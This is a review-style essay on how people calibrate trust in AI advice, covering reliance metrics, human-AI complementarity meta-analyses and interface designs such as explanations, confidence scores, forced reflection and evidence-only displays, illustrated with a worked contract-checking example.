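When an AI system states how confident it is, users can lose trust in its stated confidence as well as in its answers. In 2023 Dhuliawala and colleagues studied this with a game in which participants saw an AI's answers and stated confidence, then bet money on whether each answer was right. A few confidently wrong answers damaged participants' trust and made their bets worse, and recovery was very slow. Correct answers given with low confidence also did harm, but in a different way.

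A strong reaction to confident errors is reasonable. If an AI's answers were right 95% of the time when it stated 95% confidence, three such answers in a row would all be wrong only once in 8,000 times. A user who sees this should conclude that the confidence figures are unreliable.

Slow recovery of trust can be reasonable too. Suppose a user doesn't know whether answers the AI gives with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time or only 60% of the time. A wrong answer is eight times as likely if the rate is 60% (40% against 5%), while a right answer is only about 1.6 times as likely if the rate is 95%. It therefore takes five right answers to outweigh one wrong one. Participants who stayed cautious after the AI's confidence became accurate again lost money by it, but they couldn't be sure that the bad period was over.

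### Forgiving errors, or working around them

People who use a language model for months see it make many mistakes, and most don't settle permanently on trusting either the model or themselves. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university in 2025 for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*. All but one used language models. Thirty-five described made-up or false output as a risk, and 25 said their trust had eroded.

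Viana and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which a student notices a failure, finds a way to guard against it, and then justifies the risk that remains. One doctoral student had relied heavily on ChatGPT for statistical programming, but then noticed that a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it. The generated code included a function that produced the expected result. The student went back to documentation and online forums, and kept ChatGPT as a last resort. Another student stopped using language models to find research papers because checking for fake ones took as long as searching.

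Twenty-two students had stopped using these tools for particular tasks but still used them for others, and 31 checked output against other sources. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had become more specific. This may be a better response to errors than a general rise or fall in trust, if the students have correctly identified where the tools fail.

Viana and colleagues also suggest that users forgive a language model's failures by excusing them as humanlike mistakes. They propose that users do this more easily because the model flatters them and they tend to treat it as a person, and that users value the model more because of the effort they put into managing its faults. The interviews offer some support. One student called the model a "mathematical framework" that could not be trusted, but also thanked it and felt obliged to respect it.

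But forgiveness was the researchers' interpretation, and they did not count how many students expressed it. Students more often gave practical reasons. Thirty-three kept the tools for suitable tasks, such as tedious ones where an error would do little harm, and 29 mentioned efficiency. Seventeen cited the demands of their institutions, and one said of the competition for jobs, "if you're not doing it, somebody else is". A student who uses a model for these reasons may not have forgiven it, and may rely on it as much as before while trusting it less.

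## Does better-calibrated trust lead to better decisions?

Well-calibrated trust can stop people from ignoring a good AI system or deferring to a bad one. It doesn't help them work out which of the system's answers are wrong, and being unable to tell can harm their decisions more than trusting the system slightly too much or too little. On average, people in experiments do better with AI than without it, but worse than if the person or the AI, whichever was better at the task, had made every decision alone.

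### Asking people and watching them

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. In the best-known one, which Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000, people rate twelve statements about a system from 1 to 7. Five express distrust ("The system is deceptive") and seven express trust ("The system is reliable"). Researchers commonly reverse the distrust ratings and average all twelve.

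A person's average score on a trust questionnaire shows how much they trust a system, but not whether they trust it the right amount. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, tried to make such scores easier to interpret. They showed 938 people short videos about police facial recognition or paying by face, then had them fill in a nine-item trust questionnaire and choose a phrase such as "I mostly trust it". They used the answers to match scores to phrases. They recommend aiming for moderate to high trust, and treat "I trust it completely" as a sign of possible overtrust. This is doubtful as a general rule because the right level depends on the system, and it is reasonable to trust a pocket calculator completely to add.

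For reliance, Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of AI Reliance*, describe several common measures. The *agreement fraction* is the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the AI's, and the *switch fraction* is the share in which she changes her answer after seeing the AI's. For numerical answers there is the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

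If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 60 kg, receives an estimate of 80 kg from an algorithm and settles on 69 kg, they have moved 9 kg of the 20 kg towards the algorithm's estimate, so they have given its advice a weight of 45%. That was the average weight people gave to an algorithm's advice in Logg, Minson and Moore's experiment. Researchers can also have people pay to use a system, as Anthis and colleagues did, but they can't tell from a bid whether someone would accept a particular answer.

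Lee and See pointed out that trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they trusted an AI system and intended to rely on it followed its advice more often. But the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), with their stated trust and intentions accounting for only about 18% of the variation in how much they followed the advice.

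Better calibration doesn't always change behaviour. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system. The information helped them judge how reliable the system was, but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. But in a 2008 study of a combat identification aid, which helps soldiers tell friend from enemy, people who knew how reliable the aid was trusted and relied on it more than people who didn't.

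Reliance can also change while trust stays the same. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's answer. About half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. Average trust, measured by questionnaire, was nearly identical, at 4.40 out of 7 with the highlights and 4.45 without. But when participants had been wrong and the AI was right, those who saw the highlights switched to its answer 39% of the time, compared with 30% for the others. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05), so it may not be real. If it is, the questionnaire didn't detect it, probably because its statements were about the AI as a whole rather than any one answer.

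### A hundred contracts

Schemmer and colleagues propose judging reliance by two rates. *Relative AI reliance* is how often a person switches to the AI's answer when she was wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often she keeps her own answer when she was right and the AI was wrong. Both rates leave out cases in which the two agreed from the start, since nobody can tell whether she was relying on the AI or on herself.

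Suppose the analyst in the purchasing department checks 100 contracts for a penalty clause. She writes down yes or no for each, looks at the AI's answer, and then decides.

| First answers | Contracts | What she does next | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | Keeps her answer | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | Switches in 15 | 15 |
| Only the analyst right | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
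| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **79** |

Her relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 40%. She gets 79 contracts right, compared with 70 if she had worked alone and 80 if she had copied the AI every time. If she had always picked the right answer when she and the AI differed, she would have got 90 right.

She does worse than the AI because she rejected five of its correct answers and kept only four of her own when it was wrong. If she still switched at the same rate when the AI was right, she would need to hold firm in at least six of the ten cases where it was wrong to beat it. Her 40% is realistic, since people in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode an AI's incorrect advice about 40% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues' participants had the opposite weakness. They held firm in about 70% of cases where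 the AI was wrong but often failed to switch when it was right.

The same analyst looks different on other measures. Her final answer matches the AI's in 91 of 100 cases. Many studies count every acceptance of a wrong answer as overreliance, and by that count she overrelied on 16 of the AI's 20 errors, or 80%. But in ten of those 16 cases she had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer, so it changed her mind for the worse in only six.

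*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments. Ten used the simpler count, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used a third method, so overreliance figures from different experiments often can't be compared.

A practical drawback of Schemmer and colleagues' rates is that the person has to answer before seeing the AI's answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many real decisions don't work like this, and that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. For example, an analyst who opens the AI's summary before the contract has no first answer to compare.

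### Better than one, worse than the best

The analyst did better with the AI than alone but worse than the AI would have done without her. This is also the average result in experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

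People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person with AI would beat a randomly chosen person without it about two times in three. But people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), so on average the experiments found no complementarity.

The results varied widely, and the kind of task explained some of the variation. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the person and AI together did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did 0.19 better. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, so that gain could easily be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues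 suggest that people can leave the routine parts of creative work to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between them.

It made an even bigger difference who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks:

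| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to take advice about it. That is plausible, but a simple bias towards one's own answers could produce the same pattern. Suppose the analyst switches to correct advice 40% of the time and holds firm against wrong advice 90% of the time. With the 100 contracts above, she gets 60 + 8 + 9 = 77 right, which is worse than the AI's 80. If the two middle rows are swapped, she alone is right in 20 cases and the AI alone is right in ten. With the same rates she now gets 60 + 4 + 18 = 82, which beats both her own 80 and the AI's 70. She is no better at judging advice than before, but her bias does less harm because she is now more often right when she and the AI disagree.

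These experiments began before ChatGPT existed, and few of them used generative AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covers only generative AI and combines 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers. An agent from a different family of models then checked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors, though the first agents may still have missed relevant studies.

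The overall result barely changed. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, and 0.35 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included a test of the AI alone, and the shortfall shrinks to 0.20 if the most unusual experiments are left out. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of the job, which fits the earlier suggestion about creative work. However, Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

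*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares using an AI as an adviser with methods that collect a person's judgement and an AI's independently and then combine them. It reports that keeping the two judgements independent raises accuracy.

Better models will probably make complementarity harder to achieve in yes-or-no decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues show that if an AI is right with probability p, a person must accept more than 2p − 1 of its answers to have any chance of beating its accuracy. This threshold is 40% for an AI that is right 70% of the time and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time. Most of the answers the person rejects must also be wrong.

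### The right amount of trust and the right answers to trust

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, noticed a contradiction in how researchers explained these shortfalls. If a person using an AI does worse than the AI alone, she would have done better by always following it, so she must have relied on it too little. Yet researchers who looked at individual decisions often attributed most of the harm to overreliance, meaning accepting the AI's wrong answers.

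To resolve this, Guo and colleagues separate how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it. They define her reliance level as the share of disagreements in which her final answer is the AI's. The analyst disagreed with the AI about 30 contracts and switched to its answer on 21 of them (15 rightly and six wrongly), so her reliance level is 70%.

They then compare her score, B, with three others:

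- R₀, the baseline, is what she would get by always following the AI or always following herself, whichever is better. Here it is 80.
- R, the benchmark, is what an ideal decision-maker would get by using all the available information to choose between the two answers. If the contracts always contain enough information to settle the matter, it is 90.
- Rₘ is what the ideal decision-maker would get if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the analyst did. She would follow it in the 20 cases where it was right and in one where it was wrong, and score 89.

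The loss then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀) = (90 − 89) / 10 = 0.1

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀) = (89 − 79) / 10 = 1.0

The analyst follows the AI almost exactly as often as she should, 21 times instead of 20. She loses one contract because of that difference and ten more because she follows the AI in the wrong cases. Training her to trust the AI slightly less would barely improve her score.

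Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI of about their own ability. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they led people to rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI too often, but this accounted for very little of the shortfall. Much more of it came from people failing to tell when the AI's answer was better than their own.

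In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by also considering the human answers. Such an experiment can't show much about complementarity, however well its participants perform.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on the benchmark, which is hard to estimate because each review or test question is different and we can't observe how often the AI is right about that particular one. In their main calculations, Guo and colleagues let the ideal decision-maker learn every answer from the data, which sets an unrealistically high benchmark and makes the real participants look worse. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases together.

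The choice of benchmark can change whether the analyst is judged to rely on the AI too much or too little. Suppose nothing in the 30 disputed contracts would help anyone tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones. The best policy is then to follow the AI in all 30, since it is right in 20 of them. The ideal reliance level rises from 67% to 100%, so the analyst, at 70%, relies on the AI too little, even though she gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in six contracts.

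In the invented case, calibrated trust helps an analyst get up to ten more contracts right. She gets 70 right if she ignores the AI, and 80 if she learns that it is better than she is and follows it. To get from 80 to 90, she needs better discrimination between the AI's correct and incorrect answers.

A user who knows how often an AI is right still has to draw the right conclusion from that. Schoeffer and colleagues consider a person who can't tell good output from bad and accepts 70% of the answers of an AI that is right 70% of the time. Her acceptance rate matches the AI's accuracy, but in yes-or-no decisions she can expect to be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If she accepted every answer, she would be right 70% of the time. Someone who could tell good output from bad perfectly would also accept 70% of the answers, and would always be right.

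### Decisions without an answer key

All of these calculations require somebody to know the right answers. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers have stretched the idea of calibration to decisions that have no right answer. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is shorter, so her trust in the tool is accurate, but it has no trees for shelter, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head.

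Benk and Sokol identify three assumptions behind calibration: that there is a correct answer to judge the AI against, that the standard for judging it doesn't change, and that everyone already knows the options and goals. They borrow a distinction from decision theory between "small worlds", where people can list the possible outcomes, and "large worlds", where they can't. An analyst checking whether a contract contains a penalty clause faces a small-world question, but whether the company should commit to this supplier for five years is a large-world one, and she may find out what matters to her director only while they are discussing it.

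They add that following an AI is only one way to cope with uncertainty. The hiker could also wait for the fog to clear, turn back, or ask someone with more experience. An experiment that records only whether she accepts the recommendation can't show whether she should have considered these options instead.

Decision theorists have a fairly good answer to the first assumption. Guo and colleagues score a decision by its expected payoff, given what the person could have known at the time, and the payoff can include safety as well as speed. If the left path was too exposed for a stormy day, it had a lower expected payoff before the hiker set out, whether or not she slipped. On this view, the tool's claims about distance didn't show which path was better, so a researcher who measured trust in those claims was measuring the wrong thing. The example shows that somebody chose the payoffs badly, which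 is no reason to stop judging decisions by payoffs.

The reply is weaker on the other two. A researcher can add "wait for the fog to clear" to the list of options, but only if she thinks of it. In Guo and colleagues' framework, even the ideal decision-maker can choose only between the person's answer and the AI's, so the framework doesn't cover an analyst who rejects both and telephones the supplier. Changing standards are even harder to account for. If a chatbot persuades someone that she cares more about salary than about free time, a job that looked wrong by her old preferences may look right by her new ones. A researcher can calculate expected payoffs under either set of preferences, but the calculation gives no reason to prefer one set to the other.

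Researchers can still study reliance in such cases. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of personal and moral advice, examines how people choose between AI advisers whose recommendations and reasons match their own to different degrees. Such an experiment can show whose advice people take, but not that they relied on it too much, because there may be no correct answer to compare it with.

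Benk and Sokol are right that calibration applies more narrowly than its use suggests, but they haven't yet offered a testable replacement. They would judge a decision by whether the person structured it to reflect her goals and chose a suitable strategy, and they admit that people find it hard to call a decision good when it ends in a head injury. Large decisions also tend to contain small factual questions. The director can't look up whether to sign for five years, but he needs to know whether there is a penalty clause, and the analyst's ability to spot the AI's mistakes matters a good deal for that question.

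### Who takes part, and what they have to lose

Benk and Sokol also complain that experimenters simplify messy problems to suit their methods. Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed the tasks in recent studies in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, presented at CHI, the main HCI conference. They argue that researchers have largely overlooked the need to reproduce realistic decisions.

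Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. In almost half, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven used a simulation instead of a real AI. Three of the experiments described above asked participants to spot fake hotel reviews, which few people do as part of their job.

Participants also have little to lose. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) points out that even when an experiment deals with a high-stakes subject, such as loan defaults, a wrong answer hardly affects the participant. Schemmer and colleagues paid a bonus of 12 cents for each correct decision. For that amount, it may be sensible to accept the AI's answer without reading the review closely. The same person might take much more care over a decision that could get her fired.

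It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Professionals know more than crowd workers, which should help them notice mistakes, but they also have deadlines and other work. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, so experiments that rely on them may understate how much AI helps people who know the job.

The frequency of errors probably matters too. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate, but they selected reviews so that half of its advice was wrong, which gave them enough errors to measure how people responded. Participants resisted the bad advice about 70% of the time. An analyst whose tool makes one mistake in thirty contracts has much less reason to expect an error.

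## Which interface designs help people accept good output and reject bad?

The analyst who got 79 of 100 contracts right lost most of her marks by following the AI in the wrong cases. A better interface would help her tell its good answers from its bad ones, but one that only makes her more cautious can easily look like an improvement. Suppose her company adds a warning to every AI answer. Of the 20 contracts where only the AI is right, she now switches to its answer in 10 instead of 15. Of the 10 where only she is right, she wrongly switches in 4 instead of 6. Her overreliance has fallen by a third, which many experimenters would count as a success, but she now gets only 76 contracts right.

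Before the warning, she followed 75% of the AI's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, a gap of 15 percentage points. Afterwards, she followed 50% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, a gap of 10 points. To help her tell good answers from bad, a design has to widen that gap.

### Explanations

An explanation usually appears beside the AI's answer, as highlighted words in a text or as a sentence or two of argument. Designers hope that people who notice bad reasoning will reject the answer.

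To test this, Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online for *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could catch the other's mistakes. In most earlier experiments the AI had been much better than people, so an explanation could raise people's scores just by persuading them to agree with the AI.

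Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. On the beer reviews, people got 89% right with the confidence score alone and 88% right when highlights explained the AI's answer. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so there was little net change. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were obvious, so participants learned to be wary of it.

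Better explanations did not help either. For the LSAT questions, one of the researchers condensed a preparation book's explanations of the right answers and made up equally polished arguments for the wrong ones. Unsurprisingly, the good arguments for wrong answers misled people, and today's language models produce such arguments easily. The researchers also tried a design that showed an argument for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often on those questions but were no more accurate overall, perhaps because someone who doubts the AI's answer still has to work out the right one.

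One account of these results is that people rarely study each explanation and take its presence as a sign that the system is competent. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people have little reason to read it.

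In five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also drew its path, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

The drawn path made no detectable difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, 50 squares across, it reduced overreliance and also seemed to raise accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted this, because following a line through a large maze is far quicker than finding the way out. When the AI gave its path as a list of turns ("left, left, up"), which takes much longer to check, people overrelied about as much as they did with no explanation.

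Participants also overrelied on the AI less when they earned 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly than when they earned one cent. Liao's simple model of reliance can't explain this because it leaves out the effort of checking, which a larger reward can make worthwhile.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, two of Bansal's co-authors, conclude more generally that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that few explanations do. In a beer review, highlighting "delicious" shows which word influenced the AI, but a person still has to read the whole review to know whether the reviewer liked the beer. When an AI solves a maze, showing its path lets a person verify the answer by checking that the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall.

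This makes mazes an unusually favourable case. In the most extreme design, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and overreliance fell to zero. But only 15 people saw that version, and software that can tell when its path has crossed a wall could look for another path.

The analyst's contracts fall in between. If the tool reports a penalty clause on page 31, she can check that page. If it reports no penalty clause, there is no passage to link to, and she has to read all forty pages to be sure. Links to the source text help her catch clauses the tool has invented but do little to help her catch those it has missed.

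### Showing how sure the system is

When an interface shows a confidence percentage beside each answer, people don't have to judge the AI's reasoning themselves. If the percentages are well calibrated, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, users can accept the answers with the highest confidence and spend their time checking the rest.

Confidence scores need to be well calibrated, though. The raw scores in Bansal and colleagues' review tasks weren't, so the researchers corrected them before showing them to anyone. On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answers with the corrected scores got 89% right, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people working without it. But no group saw the AI's answers without the scores, so we can't tell how much the scores contributed.

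In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested the effect of showing an AI's confidence scores by asking people to predict which income category someone belonged to. The scores helped people calibrate their trust from case to case but did not make their decisions more accurate. According to Bansal and colleagues, people in that study got about 65% right alone, the AI got 75%, and the two together got 73%. Knowing that the AI is unsure about a case is useful only if you can do better on it yourself, and people may be unsure about the same cases.

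Most chatbots don't display a confidence percentage, so readers have to infer confidence from the text. In 2025 Steyvers and colleagues compared the probabilities that language models assigned to their answers with readers' estimates of how likely the answers were to be right. Readers' estimates were generally too high, and longer explanations raised them further without making the answers more accurate. The gap between readers' estimates and the models' probabilities narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to express the level of uncertainty those probabilities implied.

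The wording used to express uncertainty may also matter. In 2024 Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Research on humanlike design suggests that a chatbot that writes "I" can seem more credible than it deserves, but using the first person may also make its expressions of doubt more effective.

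Designers can also describe a system's weaknesses before anyone uses it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults an AI's assessments of photographs of skin lesions, some of which were cancerous. Each photograph came with a cancer score, a map of the areas that influenced the score, and a reliability score based on how closely the photograph resembled those the AI was trained on. Beforehand, some participants received little information, while others saw examples of high- or low-confidence predictions. One group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the result a great deal.

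People who knew about this weakness rated individual predictions differently from the group that had received the least information, but their overall trust in the system did not reliably differ after the researchers adjusted for earlier differences between the groups. Nobody's ratings became better calibrated over the 15 photographs, which is unsurprising because participants didn't learn which predictions were right.

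Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had learned beforehand. The set of photographs accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust in individual predictions and the AI's actual performance, while the advance information added about 3%. But much of the set's effect could have arisen because the AI was more accurate on some sets than others. Even if everybody had rated every prediction at 70%, the gap would have been larger for some sets. The set accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves. The study also measured only what people thought of the predictions, not whether they would have acted on them.

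### Making people think first

Some designs try to change how people think instead of giving them more information. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a snap judgement before it becomes a diagnosis. Psychologists call such techniques *cognitive forcing functions*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

Researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI suggested replacements with explanations, but it missed the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The three designs that delayed the advice did about equally well, so the researchers analysed them together.

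| Finding the ingredient highest in carbohydrates | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced reflection clearly reduced overreliance on this measure, though not significantly when the researchers also counted the choice of replacement (26% against 30%). People became better at telling good advice from bad, because they rejected more of the bad than of the good. But their overall accuracy did not improve much. The AI was right about three-quarters of the meals, so a small loss of accuracy on those meals nearly cancelled out the larger gain on the rest. The figures in the table imply that, when the AI was right, people got roughly 67% of meals right with forced reflection, compared with 72% when they saw the advice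 at once.

Even when they had to think first, people using the AI did much worse on the meals it got wrong than people who had no AI. Having to think first seems to reduce reliance on wrong answers without eliminating it.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people least liked and trusted the designs that helped them most when the AI was wrong, but their evidence for this trade-off is weaker than it sounds. They attribute it to a general dislike of mental effort, noting that students also tend to prefer easy lectures to demanding lessons that teach them more. People did find the forced-reflection designs more complex. But average trust was 3.72 out of 5 with these designs and 3.91 with the simpler ones, and willingness to use the system often was 3.62 against 3.78. Neither difference was statistically significant. Their main evidence is a correlation in which participants who did better when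 the AI was wrong tended to trust and like it less. That could just mean that people who noticed the AI's mistakes thought less of it, whatever design they were using.

Participants who said they enjoyed hard thinking gained more from forced reflection but liked it less, with average trust of 3.56 against 3.89. Other participants showed no such dislike, but they didn't improve significantly at choosing the complete replacement. A company that introduced such a design for everyone might mostly help the staff who were already best at the task, while also annoying them.

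Professionals may respond differently. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who examined an X-ray before seeing the AI's advice used that advice less, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. Professionals who have already formed an opinion may need a strong reason to change it.

Asking people to correct a system's mistakes can have a similar drawback. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), participants reviewed software that located objects in pictures. Those who adjusted the boxes it had drawn thought it was less accurate and trusted it less than those who only marked its answers right or wrong, although its accuracy was the same. The effect did not appear when people adjusted a list of the words that best indicated a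 text's topic, a task that is partly a matter of opinion. Correcting definite errors seems to make them stand out too much in people's minds.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest interrupting people only when it is likely to improve the decision. This would annoy people less, but forced reflection would then depend on good confidence estimates too, because the system would have to predict which of its answers were likely to be wrong.

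### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always says what he thinks you should do and then defends it, even when he isn't sure. Prudence asks what you are considering and tells you the reasons for and against it, but never gives you an answer. When Miller described them during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

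The names may have influenced the audience's vote, and people who prefer Prudence in a lecture hall may still want a quick answer at work, but Miller's argument doesn't depend on the vote. He argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option, and that explaining it makes this worse by giving reasons for that option only. Someone who finds the reasons unconvincing gets little further help. Experienced decision-makers tend to think of a few likely options and then look for evidence for and against each. Miller wants software to support that process, an approach he calls *evaluative AI*. He recommends it for fairly important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to think about.

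Le and colleagues, who include Miller, tested the idea with 302 people who had to judge whether a house's price was low, medium or high. A statistical model calculated how strongly each of six features, such as the house's age and location, supported each price range. The formula for this "weight of evidence" is

log [P(feature | this price range) / P(feature | any other price range)]

Suppose 40% of high-priced houses have excellent construction but only 10% of other houses do. Excellent construction is then four times as likely in a high-priced house, so its weight is positive and it counts as evidence for a high price. If the proportions were reversed, its weight would be negative and it would count as evidence against a high price.

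One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence but was not told which price range it concerned. The third group saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges, but no recommendation.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed with it when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 82% | 74% | 8 points |
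| Evidence only, without its price range | 59% | 54% | 5 points |
| Evidence for and against every price range | 76% | 53% | 22 points |

The second group agreed with the model less often whether it was right or wrong, so hiding the recommendation was not enough. Many of them ignored the evidence because they couldn't tell what it was evidence for. The third group was much better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. They also estimated slightly more accurately how likely each answer was to be correct, and they took no longer (about 18 minutes in both cases).

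These are probably the most encouraging results for any of the designs, but the model was wrong about half of the houses. If it had made fewer mistakes, rejecting its right answers would have reduced people's accuracy more. Suppose it had been right nine times in ten and people had behaved in the same way. The group with recommendations would have got at least 74% of the houses right, because they accepted 82% of the right answers. The group with evidence for every option would have got at most 73% right, even if they had been correct every time their answer differed from a wrong recommendation. People might behave differently with a better model, but the advantage Le and colleagues found may not hold for a tool that is seldom wrong.

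Evidence can mislead people even when they see no recommendation. In a follow-up experiment, all the evidence for one expensive house supported a medium price, and everyone who saw it chose medium. This is a limitation of the method itself. The model made its predictions by adding up the same weights, so someone who faithfully adds up the evidence will reach the model's answer, including its mistakes. To do better, they need to have information the model lacks or realise that some of its evidence is irrelevant.

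*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also warns that weighing evidence takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. The third group's times don't suggest much extra work, but its participants had only six features and three options to consider, and a doctor with a patient's full history would have far more.

In an emergency, people may have no time to weigh a recommendation. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants worked through simulated medical emergencies. Some displays summarised information about the patient, and others added a recommendation at the end. In 31 of the 102 decisions for which the system had prepared a wrong recommendation, participants answered and moved on before it appeared. Of 203 decisions with a correct recommendation, 132 matched it. One participant said the advice was mostly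 "confirming what I planned already". Participants ranked both kinds of display above having no AI support, which suggests that they valued the summary even without a recommendation.

### Less overreliance, or just less reliance?

People using two different designs can make equally accurate decisions but different kinds of mistake. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), which compares recommendations with evidence-only designs, therefore uses two measures from signal detection theory. *Sensitivity* is how well people tell two kinds of case apart, and the *decision criterion* is how readily they say yes. The warning on the analyst's contracts, for example, would have changed her criterion without improving her sensitivity.

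Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked much the same question about designs for language models. Each of their 400 participants answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. Half the advice on the LSAT questions was wrong.

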